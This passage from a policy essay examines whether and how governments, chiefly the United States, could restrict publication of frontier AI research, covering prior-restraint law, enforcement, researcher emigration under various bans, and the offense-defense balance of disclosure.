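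If the research is speech, an order against publishing it is a "prior restraint", meaning that the government stops the speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study, so classifying a document is not enough to justify an order. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

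The government has met this test at least once. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be classified from the moment it is created. Others can easily defeat an order against one publisher by publishing similar information themselves.

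In September 2025, Mark and Scher noted that AI had not yet caused any destruction that the government could cite as evidence. The encryption weaknesses found in 2026 may give the government a stronger case. A paper explaining how to break widely used encryption might meet the test, since criminals could use the method before organisations replaced their systems. A paper on a more efficient way to train AI probably would not, because any disaster would depend on several further steps. Yet such methods are among the main things the MIRI treaty would bar people from publishing.

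The government would also need a new law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has clear permission to classify AI research in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to regulate AI, is a poor substitute because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

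A new agency might be too slow, because a major rule can require 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. That total of 240 days is more than twice the estimated 90-day American lead over China. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps.

Such restrictions would still be hard to enforce. A trial for leaking secrets can expose more of them, so the government often punishes leakers in other ways. It also frequently discovers leaks too late. In 2023, classified military documents circulated in Discord chat rooms before the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who later pleaded guilty. Someone who learns an AI secret may be able to start testing it on a personal computer, unlike someone who learns a nuclear secret.

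Restricting publication would therefore be a difficult first step for the United States, because the Constitution protects publication more strongly than most other parts of research. The government could more easily refuse to fund the work or limit large training runs. A treaty would not help, since it cannot override the First Amendment. The NSA's reported pause avoided a court case because the companies apparently agreed to it.

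### If one country acts alone

If the United States alone banned frontier AI research, researchers could legally continue it in Toronto, London or Paris, as long as they did not reveal secrets they had learned in the United States. A ban would give them a much stronger reason to leave than a publication rule would, because those who stayed could not continue their work.

Suppose that 3,000 of the world's 5,000 frontier researchers work in the United States, and that after the ban a fifth of them move abroad and the rest stop doing this research. The number still doing it falls from 5,000 to 2,600, so worldwide progress probably slows. But other countries now have 2,600 researchers instead of 2,000, an increase of 30 per cent. Those countries would gain less from the newcomers if they lacked chips, and the United States could refuse to export more chips to them.

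In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The 90-day estimate reported in December 2026 suggests that catching up might now take less time. A longer pause would leave the United States behind and still facing the danger of superintelligence built elsewhere.

Classifying AI research would do less damage to the United States' lead than banning it, because people with clearances could continue the work. Universities, startups and foreign researchers would suffer most. If many of the foreign researchers left, the country could lose some of its best people to the competitors it was trying to keep the research from.

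### If allies act together

A researcher could not escape a joint ban by moving from one allied country to another. Most would have to change subject or move outside the alliance, where the main alternative would be China. Few Western researchers seem likely to go there, especially now that China restricts the travel of its AI experts. Moving to China is more realistic for researchers of Chinese origin. Few of the leading ones did so between 2019 and 2025, but they could still do frontier research in the United States then.

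Joint action would stop the allies from gaining at one another's expense. It would not by itself make the pause last much longer, because the nearest competitor is Chinese. The allies could also make it harder for China to use the researchers it attracted, by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But Chinese companies have begun to make their own AI chips, and DeepSeek responded to earlier export controls by finding ways to train good models with less computing power.

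### If nearly all states act

Scher and colleagues think that if China were the only country to join the United States, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they want almost every country to take part. A researcher would then have nowhere to continue banned work legally. A company could not avoid the treaty by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, because each government would have to stop the activity on its own territory.

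Under the treaty, most researchers would have to move to permitted uses of AI, safety research or another field. A country that refused to sign could try to recruit them, and even a few dozen experts might transform a small country's research. Treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips to a country that hadn't signed, and could then impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the treaty would allow sabotage and military strikes against projects to build superintelligence.

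The United States would give up its lead, but a rival could not legally overtake it by hiring its scientists. Countries could still compete to make the best use of existing models. The greatest threat to a country's standing would be cheating by others, since a government with a secret laboratory could pull ahead of those that complied. The treaty would offer asylum to people who exposed such projects, so some researchers might emigrate because they objected to the work.

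No government has agreed to such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist. They suggest that the United States and China begin by making public commitments and exchanging information. These steps would give researchers little reason to move.

### Research that goes underground

A ban might also lead researchers who stay in the country to hide their work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) raised the objection that stricter journals and conferences could create a "black market" for research, but expected career incentives to keep most researchers within the rules. It added that a rejected paper would probably attract few readers, while a respected journal can draw attention to harmful work and make it seem sound.

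The argument about careers is less convincing for a criminal ban. A researcher whose paper is rejected by a journal can switch to a safer topic and keep the same job. If a whole field becomes illegal, its researchers lose the careers that gave them a reason to obey. A government with a secret project could offer them pay, colleagues and even classified journals, as the American weapons laboratories did. But prison is a much stronger deterrent than rejection by a journal, so a ban might still leave far fewer people doing the research.

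The institute also warned that stricter standards could hurt new researchers in countries where the field is young. Experienced researchers at large institutions might still hear about unpublished work from friends, but newcomers rely more on papers, so a restriction could unintentionally widen the gap between them.

### Ideas that travel with people

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that contracts and trade secret law can stop researchers who change jobs from revealing particular facts but not from using their general expertise. It cites research showing that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. American expertise could therefore spread quickly if many of them moved there.

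The article also shows how quickly a lead in AI can shrink. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But Chinese companies narrowed the gap while many researchers published freely and many developers released their models, so their progress does not show how fast ideas would spread if people could carry them only in their heads.

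The article uses these figures to argue against abandoning safety rules to win a race, but they could support either side of the argument about publication. If rivals catch up within months, secrecy protects little, but a country that slows its own research also gives up only a short-lived lead.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Restricting a paper makes people safer only if the paper would have helped attackers more than defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe explain how to compare these effects. Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the result themselves or cannot understand it. It helps them most if they can use the result but could not have discovered it. Defenders gain if they learn something new and can turn it into an affordable remedy.

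A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Burglars could use the method immediately, and the only complete remedy was for owners to replace the whole master-key system, which was expensive.

AI research includes examples of both kinds. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described accidentally applying a penalty to the model's written reasoning. This resembles a software flaw, because other companies can easily check their own training for the same mistake. A weakness in encryption is closer to the lock, since organisations need months to replace their systems. A better general training method has no remedy. Withholding it would hinder criminals, small companies and other groups that could not have invented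 it more than a leading Chinese laboratory, which might soon find it independently. This supports secrecy as a defence against misuse more than as a way to preserve a national lead.

Researchers sometimes say that withholding a paper is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these researchers should consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is reasonable advice if others are likely to follow the same rule, but a government acting alone can't assume that they will.

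Governments also have options between full publication and a ban. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a series of possible disclosures, from a bare idea to a detailed paper, working code and a finished product. Each step makes misuse easier. A rule that held back only code and trained models would let authors claim credit for their ideas, and the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers suggests that many would accept it. But it would not satisfy the treaty's supporters, who fear the ideas themselves. A capable laboratory could probably have built a transformer from the original paper, without Google's code.
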